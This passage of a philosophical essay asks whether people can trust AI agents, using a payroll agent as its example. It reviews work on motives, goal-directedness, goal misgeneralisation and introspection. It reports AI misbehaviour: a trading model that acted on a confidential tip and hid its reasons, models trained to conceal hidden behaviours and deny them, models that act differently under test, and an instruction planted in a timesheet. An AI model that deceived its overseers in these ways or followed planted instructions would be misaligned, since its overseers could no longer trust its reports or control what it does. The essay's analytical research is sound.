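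Bringsjord and Govindarajulu never deal with the exception in their proof. Because the observer can't foresee a surprise, they conclude that it will find the agent untrustworthy. To justify this step, they would have to show that an autonomous and creative agent can't give anyone a reason to trust it, which their definitions don't imply. The ideal observer is also the most likely to have such a reason, because it knows the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. If the agent firmly intends to run the payroll and has no wish to surprise anyone, the observer has an excellent basis for trust.

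With the exception included, the theorem would be that an autonomous and creative trustee is untrustworthy *unless* there is some reason to trust it. This is closer to the informal principle, which is qualified by "tend to be", but it is also true of other trustees, such as clerks, banks and bridges.

### Creative people

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's theorem is about agents in general, so it could apply to people as well as machines. People surprise one another, and most of us think of ourselves as autonomous. If the theorem covers people, a manager's most inventive clerk is untrustworthy by nature, and so is any replacement who can surprise the manager.

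Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept this, though one might take it as a sign that the argument proves too much. They say the principle seems to be "flat-out true" of human beings, and cite a popular book by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely. According to Ariely, people want to profit from dishonesty but also want to think well of themselves, and resolve the conflict by inventing stories that excuse what they do.

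The research behind this claim includes five experiments in *The Dark Side of Creativity* (Gino and Ariely, 2012). In one, 97 students filled in questionnaires about their creativity and took short intelligence tests. A week later they did laboratory tasks in which they could cheat to earn more money. Those with more creative personalities tended to cheat more, and creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did. In another experiment, people prompted to think creatively cheated more than a control group. Gino and Ariely concluded that creative people are better at justifying their dishonesty to themselves.

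A later study appeared to confirm the link between creativity and dishonesty, but *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (2023) reports that the study's results were fraudulent and that it has been retracted. It also reports that several studies in other fields, which used a similar method to put people into a particular frame of mind, failed to replicate the original findings. Another well-known study of honesty that Ariely co-wrote, about asking people to sign a declaration before filling in a form, also contained faked data.

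*More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022), by contrast, reports on an analysis of 36 studies that found a positive relationship between creativity and unethical behaviour. The researchers thought that some studies had missed it because they relied on self-reports instead of observing behaviour. However, the analysis appeared before the retraction, and combining studies doesn't correct for fraud in any of them. A modest link between creativity and dishonesty may well exist, but this evidence doesn't justify calling it "flat-out true".

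Even a strong link would support a different conclusion from the theorem's. Gino and Ariely describe most people as cheating a little when they have the chance, but much less than they could. That is a good reason to check what people say, but an observer could predict such behaviour quite well, so it doesn't make their choices unknowable.

In a footnote, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu allow that the experiments show only that many or most people routinely lie, and that the reader, like the two of them, may be an exception. This concession undermines the theorem. If someone can be autonomous, creative and reliably honest, then autonomy and creativity don't make a person untrustworthy by nature, and trustworthiness depends on how the person uses them.

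### The remedy

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu expect sceptics to call their definitions ad hoc, and admit that other kinds of creativity or autonomy might not lead to the same result. They invite others to try the argument in different formal systems. They believe that autonomy, creativity and untrustworthiness are deeply connected, and that their theorem captures this connection only roughly. They worry most about autonomous and creative machines that will also be powerful.

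In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) defends a similar conclusion about generative AI, the family of programs that includes the payroll agent. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had already suggested in a footnote that machines built mainly by deep learning or reinforcement learning would presumably be untrustworthy by nature. They did not go into the reasons, but they probably had in mind that nobody can derive what such a machine will do from explicit rules.

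They want ethical and legal controls on autonomous and creative machines, but they don't propose giving up on them, because they expect them to do a lot of good. The logic they used for their simulations has an operator for obligation, and they suggest using it to state binding rules, such as a rule that no machine may go against people's desires in certain circumstances. They also imagine "trust-aware" machines that would have the goal of keeping people's trust and combine creativity with what they call prudence.

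These are sensible suggestions, but they are hard to reconcile with the theorem. Suppose the payroll agent has a rule against moving money to accounts that aren't on the staff list. If it is still autonomous and creative, the theorem still applies and it is as untrustworthy as before. The rule could make it trustworthy only by giving the observer another rational basis for trust, which is the exception that the proof ignores. A machine with the goal of keeping people's trust raises a further problem, because it could pursue that goal by hiding its mistakes.

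### Autonomous and therefore ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence, meaning freedom from outside control. A student who insists that two plus two is five isn't showing his autonomy, in their view, because autonomous choices need a rational basis. Their argument has four steps:

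1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons have to meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical.

A mosquito's bite has a biological explanation but no reasons behind it, so it isn't an action. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, his behaviour also has a biological explanation, but it is an action because it makes sense in light of his reasons, even if they are poor ones.

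The ethics comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that if certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient to deceive people. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive anyone. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons are self-contradictory. Some lies pass this test. Workers in an Amsterdam office building told the police they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, to avoid giving the family away. They could still achieve that purpose even if everyone in their position lied and the police stopped believing them.

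A payroll agent that took money whenever nobody would notice would fail the test, because firms wouldn't leave their accounts with payroll agents if all of them did this. By this reasoning, a truly autonomous agent would never embezzle. It could also be predictable. In an earlier version under the same title, Hooker (2018) imagines owning a household robot whose behaviour he could fully work out from its program. One day it doesn't wash the dishes, and explains that its mechanic has found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. Hooker thinks he could reasonably treat the robot as an agent, because the reasons it gives make sense of its behaviour.

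The weak step is the claim that unethical reasons can't explain what someone does. If a clerk steals from the payroll account to pay his gambling debts, his debts explain the theft. Perhaps he couldn't want everyone in his position to steal. That makes him unfair, but it doesn't make his theft involuntary, like a hiccup. If Hooker and Kim insist that it does, they are only refusing to call the theft an "action", which doesn't change what he did.

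An ethical agent might also do less for the manager than she wants. Hooker expects that designers could give autonomous machines almost any ethical goals, but he admits that people's preferences may change and leave the machines working against them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish teaching machines what people prefer from teaching them ethics, and the two can conflict in the payroll office. If the manager wanted to delay wages by a week to improve the firm's figures, an ethical agent wouldn't share her goal. Her staff might be very glad of that, but on Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's account she couldn't trust the agent with the task.

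Hooker and Kim call the challenge of building such a machine extremely daunting, and they don't claim that anyone can do it yet. Hooker grants that some attempts, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and recommends safeguards.

Hooker and Kim also recognise that a designer can state a machine's reasons misleadingly. They imagine a self-driving ambulance with thousands of narrow instructions, each telling it to use its siren for a non-urgent journey between two particular places at a particular hour. Each instruction would pass the test because it would apply too rarely to change how other drivers behave. But the real reason behind them all is to save time, which fails the test because drivers would soon ignore every siren. So the test works only on an agent's real reasons. In a machine that runs on a neural network, they add, the network's output is a cause of what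 the machine does, not a reason for it. The manager's agent can produce a paragraph explaining any payment she asks about, but on their view she would still need to know whether there was a reason behind the payment.

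## Do AI systems have motives that a belief could be about?

A manager like Joyce can look for the reason behind a payment her payroll agent made only if the agent has reasons. Several philosophers think that AI systems have none, or none of the kind that matters to trust. If they are right, the agent doesn't want anything, and Joyce doesn't need to wonder about its motives.

### The case against motives

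Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument before criticising it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or respects moral obligations towards the trustor.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems can't be trustworthy.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. In his example, a burglar named Stan plans his break-in around a wealthy homeowner's habit of going out at nine every Monday. Stan relies on her to go out but hardly trusts her to. A patient whose doctor has treated his chronic illness for 15 years does trust the doctor to relieve his pain. Hatherley explains the difference by the doctor's motives and obligations, and thinks a medical AI has neither. If a program misses a diagnosis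 and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital, but not the program. He concludes that trusting an AI system is like trusting the sun to rise.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) agrees. Ryan allows that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he argues that it can't betray them, because it has no feelings towards them and bears no responsibility for what it does. Only accounts that treat trust as a prediction can then apply to AI, and Ryan regards such trust as mere reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies avoid responsibility for what they sell.

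Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, holds that trust is a relationship between peers and that no person is the peer of a piece of software. Nobody should need to trust an AI system, she argues, because engineers can build it so that people can find out what it did and hold its makers to account. She writes that after every fatal crash of a driverless car up to that time, people knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. On her view, if an AI agent runs the payroll and staff aren't paid, their manager should be able to read the agent's logs and claim damages from the vendor. That is good advice whether or not the agent has motives, but the manager also has to decide before she goes on holiday whether to leave the payroll with the agent, and the logs can't show her what it will do while she is away.

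The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues point out that people who take this view can't call AI systems untrustworthy either. That would be a category mistake, because on this view neither term applies to AI.

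The no-motives view gives Bringsjord and Govindarajulu little help. If the agent wants nothing, then it is false that it wants the staff to get the correct pay and wants to run the payroll for that purpose. Anyone who understood this would lack the required belief and so, by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's stipulation, would find every AI system untrustworthy. But they would find every hammer untrustworthy in the same sense, because hammers have no motives either.

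The socio-cognitive model, by contrast, drops the beliefs about willingness, persistence and self-confidence when the trustee has no mind. A proof that Joyce's agent had no motives would therefore remove one obstacle to trusting it. People often find a simple machine easier to trust than a stranger, since it can't be plotting anything. But Joyce would lose a reason to expect sensible behaviour in situations she hasn't tested, such as a payday that falls on a Saturday, because a trustee with no aims can't adapt its behaviour to serve them.

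The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI systems have no motives, which its proponents tend to assume rather than argue for. Hatherley was writing about programs such as those that detect eye disease in photographs, and Ryan limited his paper to systems built for specific tasks. It is hard to see what such programs could be trying to do. But an agent that looks for a missing timesheet, retries the bank's server when it doesn't respond, and stops once the file has gone through at least behaves as if it were trying to do something.

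Pritchard's argument concerns beliefs rather than motives. Generative AI learns to imitate human reasoning from huge quantities of human writing, and he holds that a successful imitation of thinking isn't thinking. He points to image programs that describe one picture correctly but get another wrong, even though the two look identical to a person. Such mistakes are good evidence that the programs don't see pictures as people do, but weaker evidence that they have no beliefs or aims, since a mind could work very differently from ours and still have both.

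### Ascribing aims in order to predict

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to talk about what a machine wants without first deciding whether it has an inner life. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* quotes his method, which starts by treating the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. You then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For Dennett, an intentional system is any system whose behaviour this method explains well.

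Other methods work better for simpler things. *Interrogating artificial agency* gives the example of a thermostat. Describing how its circuit opens and closes using only the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, would miss what the device is designed to do. The design stance means predicting the thermostat's behavior from its design. This also works for a payroll spreadsheet, because somebody wrote each formula for a purpose. But nobody wrote down in advance each step that a language-model agent will take, so its users often have to predict its behavior by asking what it is trying to do.

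Joyce might wonder whether her agent is trying to send a file on the 25th or to get the staff paid by the 25th. As with the clerk, the two aims would lead to different actions when the 25th is a Saturday. A belief about what the agent wants therefore has content, because it leads Joyce to expect some things and not others. On Dennett's view, p can be true of a machine, and Joyce can collect evidence for or against it.

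Ascribing an aim to a system explains more when the system can find several routes to the same result. We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, and one might object that this makes motives too easy to ascribe, but the description explains little. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps switching it on and cannot try another way to heat the room. An agent that asks a supervisor for a missing timesheet, and then works out the hours from the door-entry records when the supervisor is ill, gives us better reason to talk about its aims.

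A more serious objection is that an AI system's motives may not be stable. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the intentional stance works well for animals because each has a continuous body that maintains itself, which makes its behaviour regular. Predictions are more likely to fail for a system that has nothing comparable. A clerk seldom changes overnight, but a vendor could replace the model inside Joyce's agent the night before payday, and everything she had learned about the old model's aims might then be out of date.

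In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2021) defend trust in medical AI against the objections that such trust is confused or dangerous. Zanotti and colleagues describe their position as requiring a trustworthy system to have intentions, but in a sense weak enough for a machine to have them. Starke and colleagues also allow a form of indirect trust, in which the intentions are those of the people who develop and check the program. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study of tools for diagnosing rare diseases, adopts this indirect form.

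The vendor's staff clearly have motives, so indirect trust gives the manager something real to hold a belief about. But the manager is then trusting the vendor instead of the agent, and a vendor that sincerely wants wages to be right can still train an agent that aims at something else.

### Goals without minds

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) tries to separate the useful question about goals from the dispute over whether machines have minds. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a claim about the world, such as the claim that the staff are underpaid. A manager would want to know whether an agent believes this claim, is supposing it for the sake of argument or is trying to make it true.

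Knowing which concepts are active inside a system therefore isn't enough to know its motives. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that intends to kill humans, or in one that is following a rule against killing them. Chalmers wants researchers to work out a system's whole attitudes from its internal mechanisms and behaviour, and he calls this propositional interpretability.

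Many people deny that AI systems have desires because they think only a mind can have them. Chalmers suggests that researchers who want to avoid this debate use a broader class of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind but help explain what a system does. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Whether any machine has *genuine* desires remains open, though he suspects the question is partly verbal. "Desire" may have several meanings, and a machine might have desires in only some of those senses.

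A generalised goal is enough for open delegation, because open delegation depends on what the agent is aiming at, not on whether it likes the staff. Even if Hatherley is right that programs have no goodwill, this program may still be aiming at correct pay. But a generalised goal isn't enough if the manager wants the agent to care about her staff.

It is harder to say what gives a system one goal rather than another. Chalmers mentions a common principle, that a system desires a result roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the result about if its beliefs were true. But different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same action. Suppose the agent underpays the night staff. It might know the overtime rules and want to keep the wage bill down, or it might want to pay everyone correctly and be wrong about the rules, and Brenda's logs may fit either explanation.

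David Lewis posed a version of this problem in 1974. He imagined trying to discover the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl, starting from complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system. Nobody has such knowledge of a person. But with an AI system, as Chalmers points out, researchers can have nearly all the computational facts, including what it would do under different conditions. He would like them to build a "thought logger", a program that lists another system's attitudes as they arise. For the payroll, an entry might look like this:

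- Goal: the staff have their wages by the 25th.
- Judgment (credence 0.9): the bank makes no payments on the 25th.
- Goal: the file goes out on the 24th.

No such logger exists, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Existing methods also reveal beliefs more readily than goals. Researchers can check whether an internal pattern matches the position of the pieces in the board game Othello or the facts of a small imaginary world, but they usually have no independent record of the system's goals to check a pattern against.

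### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Researchers can still measure a model's goal-directedness, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines as its tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures often equated goal-directedness with success at the task, which confuses a model that lacks the necessary abilities with one that has them but doesn't use them.

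Like Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, they used a toy world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model wasn't told their heights, but it could measure any block any number of times. Each measurement contained a random error, so a model trying to get a good result would measure every block several times.

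They also tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how well it would do on the larger task if it made full use of that ability. They then compared three results:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

Suppose stacking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model that could reach 17 using its full ability actually reaches 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

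Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the model also had to build the towers. To make this harder, the researchers gave each action a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed, even though the tasks were fairly simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and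 not just one puzzle.

The scores are a poor guide to current agents, since the models tested are well over a year old. But the method is useful to a trustor because it separates two terms in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, ability and will-do. An agent that can compare every timesheet with the door-entry records but checks only the first ten has the same problem as a capable clerk who doesn't make the effort, and more training in the tax rules won't fix it.

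The test doesn't show why a model pursues the goal. An agent that was behaving well only until it got access to a larger account could score 1 every month until then. Everitt and colleagues also used persistence, measured by the number of measurements a model takes, as a sign of goal-directedness. But they warn that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a model that measures a block 40 times may be acting out of something like habit.

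A high goal-directedness score isn't always desirable. They point out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. A payroll agent that would take money from the pension fund to avoid paying people a day late is more goal-directed than any manager should want.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of this general kind, which vary the environment and set tasks with several goals, with probes of the agent's internal representations. Internal evidence could help in the case of the underpaid night staff, where the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a bad aim or a mistaken belief.

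In all these tests the researchers chose the goal. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two possible outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain the choices. If a model prefers a pay rise to a holiday, a holiday to a new desk and a new desk to a pay rise, no ranking fits those choices. They found that larger models chose more coherently.

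Coherent answers are some evidence of coherent preferences, but they can have other sources. A model trained on millions of human opinions may have learned which outcomes people usually rank above others and repeat that ranking without being disposed to act on it. Forcing a model to choose also produces an answer even when it has no preference. People say things in surveys that they don't act on, so the better test is what a model does when it has tools and something to gain or lose.

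A model could have incoherent preferences and still want things, as people do when their preferences are circular. The manager only needs her clerk to have a steady intention to pay people correctly, not a consistent ranking of every possible state of the world.

### One model, several characters

On the same morning, copies of the language model inside Joyce's agent might be running her payroll, playing a pirate in a children's game and haggling over sofas for a furniture shop. The pirate seeks treasure and the haggler seeks a high price. Does the model want all of these things, or none of them?

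One might compare a language model to an actor. A man playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne, but he has wants of his own, such as to perform well. If the comparison holds, a single set of motives lies behind all the model's roles, and Joyce should try to find out what it is. But we know about the actor's own wants largely because we can meet him after the show, and a language model may have nothing like a life offstage. The polite assistant that answers when nobody has asked for a character could itself be a role, one the model has practised far more than the others.

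Alternatively, each character could count as a separate agent. Joyce could then believe that the payroll agent wants the staff to get the correct pay, whatever the pirate wants. This fits the way people ascribe aims to predict behaviour, because knowing that the pirate wants treasure is useful to a child playing the game but not to Joyce. But characters can change quickly. If somebody hides a sentence in a timesheet telling the agent to act as a generous employer and double everyone's overtime, it might do so, whereas a human clerk would probably report the sentence.

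Chalmers, for a different purpose, distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositions that may lie idle for years. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would lie in the current activity, and dispositions would lie in the weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Copies of the same model share their weights but not their current activity, so the payroll agent and the pirate can have different active goals while sharing every disposition, including the disposition to become a pirate when asked.

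For Joyce, the trustee is the agent as her firm has set it up, and the willingness belief is about the goal active in that agent. Her belief about persistence also depends on the shared dispositions, because they determine what would make the agent drop the goal. Everitt and colleagues found consistency across tasks, which is weak evidence that some of these dispositions come from the model rather than the prompt. But a model's effort on block tasks is little evidence of which instructions would make it start working for someone else.

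### Trustworthiness without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that we can judge whether a machine is trustworthy without settling whether it has motives. If we learned that self-driving cars have no goodwill or character, we would still want to distinguish the trustworthy ones from the rest. They define trustworthiness as a strong enough disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

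An artefact gets a design function from what its designer meant it to do, and it may also acquire a function through a history of success. People kept making knives because they cut things well enough to be useful, so cutting is also their function in this historical sense. Hearts have only a historical function. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed it and it cannot make promises.

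When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the historical one normally takes precedence. They imagine a cancer-detection program whose design prevents it from recognising the most common tumours. It works exactly as designed, but it fails to do what keeps such programs in use, so it isn't trustworthy. They think Hawley's account has trouble with this case because, if a machine's commitments come from its design, the program meets all of them. On her account, a self-driving car that never took on a commitment to drive anyone anywhere would also be fully trustworthy.

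People keep using payroll agents because the agents get staff paid correctly. If that is their function, an agent strongly disposed to do it is trustworthy regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it, and the manager doesn't need to believe p.

The account runs into difficulty with YouTube's recommendation system. The system has survived because it keeps people watching, which brings in advertising money, but it has also steered viewers towards conspiracy theories. If its function is to keep people watching, the account seems to imply that it is highly trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could restrict their account to functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as spotting tumours or recognising faces. But that would exclude programs that write useful code, as well as the payroll agent, whose job is to carry out a task.

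They might do better to make trustworthiness relative to a goal, as the four-place account of trust does. The recommender would then be trustworthy for a company that wants people to keep watching, but not for a viewer who wants to learn about vaccines. They would still have to decide whose benefit determines a system's function. Payroll agents stay on the market because managers renew their subscriptions when they see no mistakes, so an agent that was good at hiding its mistakes would stay on the market just as well as one that made none.

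Zanotti and colleagues give up looking for a single notion of trust that covers people and machines, and propose a separate one for AI. It shares three features with trust between people: the trustee is reliable, reliability alone isn't enough, and the trustor is vulnerable. Beyond reliability, trust in AI requires things such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, rather than goodwill. Some programs for detecting skin cancer match doctors in tests but do markedly worse on dark skin. Similarly, a payroll agent might get 99 payslips in 100 right but make nearly all its mistakes on the part-time cleaners' payslips.

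This account also works without a belief about motives, and it has the advantage of requiring Joyce to consider who suffers from the errors as well as how many there are. A sceptic could object that the word "trust" adds nothing to "reliable, fair and transparent". The account's proponents answer that people still face risks that checking can't remove, and that trust helps them cope with those risks whether the trustee is a doctor or a program.

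Pritchard also has a test for machines that doesn't involve motives, but generative AI fails it. He thinks trusting an object is appropriate only when the result is safe, meaning that it couldn't easily go wrong. Safety in this sense is different from a high success rate. For example, a parachute might open 99 times in 100 but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fail each time. Few people would trust that parachute, despite its success rate.

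He argues that generative AI is like this when people use it as a source of information. It is usually right, but it sometimes invents facts and sources for them. When a user objects, it usually admits the mistake at once, which he takes as a sign that it was indifferent to the truth rather than confused or lying. An indifferent source could easily be wrong next time. He accepts that people can still learn from it if they check what it tells them.

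A manager can likewise make her payroll safer without changing the agent. She can have a colleague check each file and the bank block unusual payments, just as skydivers carry a reserve parachute. Without such checks, whether the agent could easily go wrong depends partly on why it has been right so far. If it has been accurate because it aims at correct pay, an unusual month is less of a worry. But if accuracy has only been the easiest way to avoid complaints, the agent could easily underpay someone who has left the firm and is unlikely to complain. The manager may be unable to tell which is the case from twelve months of correct payslips.

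## What can be found out about an AI system's motives?

A year of correct payslips may not show Joyce whether her agent is aiming at correct pay or only at avoiding complaints, so she needs other evidence. She could watch what the agent does in an unusual month, ask it what it is trying to do, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. She could also consult researchers who have examined the model's internal workings, a kind of evidence that isn't available for a human clerk.

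### Several goals, one record

To infer a goal from behaviour, one asks how likely each possible goal would make that behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a formula:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here R is a goal the system might have, τ is what the system did, and P(R) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

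Suppose Joyce initially thinks her agent is four times as likely to be aiming at correct pay as at avoiding complaints. If both goals make twelve correct payrolls equally likely, the odds after a year are still four to one, and more such payrolls wouldn't change them. Then she discovers that the firm owes overtime to a former employee who hasn't noticed. An agent aiming at correct pay might send the money 95% of the time, and one avoiding complaints 20% of the time. With those numbers, if her agent sends the money, the odds rise to 4 × 0.95/0.20, or nineteen to one. If it doesn't, they fall to 4 × 0.05/0.80, or one to four.

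Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small game-playing programs. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to do more of whatever has earned it a reward. In the video game CoinRun, the program starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. It earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program generally ran past it to the end. It still dodged the monsters, so it had kept its skills, but it seemed to have learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

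Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system remains capable outside the conditions of its training but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. This differs from a failure of ability, as when a game-playing program is killed by monsters in an unfamiliar level. They think a misgeneralised goal may be more dangerous, since the system can use all its skills to pursue the wrong thing.

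The researchers guessed that the program's goal was to go right, but it might have been heading for the wall, which would have looked the same in training. Their further tests favoured going right. People can therefore use behaviour to decide between rival goals, but somebody has to think of the rivals and build a situation in which they lead to different actions. The program also missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may still have attracted it slightly.

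Other games produced different mistakes. In one maze, the program learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the program earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Similarly, a payroll agent that earned rewards in training whenever the bank accepted a file might come to treat getting files accepted as an end in itself.

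More varied training helps. The CoinRun program did much better once the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with another method, in which the program kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. But a few exceptions aren't always enough. A program that had to find cheese in a maze kept using the top right-hand corner as a guide until the cheese could be almost anywhere in quite a large region during training.

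A language model is trained on a lot of text about wages, so it is less likely than a game-playing program to confuse being paid with something as unrelated as being on the right of the screen. But the difficulty comes from the evidence, so it applies to programs of any size. Joyce could ask the vendor whether the agent's training included cases in which paying people correctly and keeping them quiet required different actions. If the vendor had never thought about this, she would learn something from that too.

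Bad behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, compare AI systems with employees who betray an organisation from inside. They discuss a language model that traded shares on a confidential tip, although its instructions suggested that management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. They suggest that it may simply have pursued its stated goal of making money and missed the implication, obvious to most people, that it is best to do what management says. This would explain the trade better than the concealment, since a model that saw no problem with the trade would have had no need to hide its reasons.

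Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, which makes their good behaviour there weaker evidence about an ordinary payday.

### What models say about themselves

Joyce could ask her agent what it is trying to do. Asking works fairly well with people, partly because most of them get nervous when they lie and others have learned to notice. An AI agent may not show any signs of lying. Its developers have trained it to describe itself in certain ways, and it has learned from millions of pages in which people explain their motives. It could therefore give a convincing answer that isn't based on its internal states.

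To check whether a model's reports ever depend on its internal states, a researcher needs to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted known states into a model. A language model's activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded this activity while a model from Anthropic's Claude family read text in capital letters, and subtracted the activity recorded for a comparison text. Lindsey treated the difference as the model's internal pattern for capitals, then added it to the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

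Claude Opus 4.1 answered immediately that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. The speed matters because the model hadn't yet written anything from which it could have guessed what Lindsey had done. But Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best of the models tested, succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the pattern at the right strength and in the right part of the network. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". When a model also remarked that the thought felt too intense, it may have made that part up.

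Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuinely introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own output, and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that the last condition is met.

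The most important condition for Joyce is that the report depends on the state it describes. Language models accurately describe themselves as transformers, the type of neural network that most of them use, but they may do so only because training taught them the phrase. Her agent might likewise be right when it says it is aiming at correct pay, but keep saying so after its aim had changed.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to addressing the willingness belief. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer, where it made no sense, and the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently checked its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant to say "bread". This is some evidence that a model's report of an intention can depend on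 a real internal state, although here Lindsey had planted the intention that the model claimed. The experiment also tested only the intention to write one word, which is very different from an intention to run the payroll on the 25th.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test with 500 concepts on models that anyone can download. In the main version of the test, Google's Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. This reliability came from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model claimed to notice an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the researchers had injected one. In another model, the ability appeared after training that compared better answers with worse ones, but not after training the model only to imitate good answers.

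Post-training may also hide part of the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, it noticed 63.8 per cent of the injected thoughts, up from 10.8, but its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. It noticed and correctly named the thought in 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, it missed more of them and raised more false alarms. Joyce would probably ask her agent this vaguer kind of question.

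Neither study tested reports about lasting aims. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or steering users towards emotional attachment. At first the models often confessed when asked directly, so they seem to have had some knowledge of their own dispositions. The researchers then rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing and trained the models on the new versions. After that, the models confessed much less often but still had the behaviours.

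An agent's denial is weak evidence if its developers could have trained it to deny things, even unintentionally. A confession isn't conclusive either, because when Sheshadri and colleagues used an internal pattern to push models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

### What models write before they act

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Joyce's agent might write that the 25th is a Saturday, so the file should go to the bank on Friday. If these sentences lead to the action, she can read her agent's reasons before it acts, which she can't do with a clerk. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful when its written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

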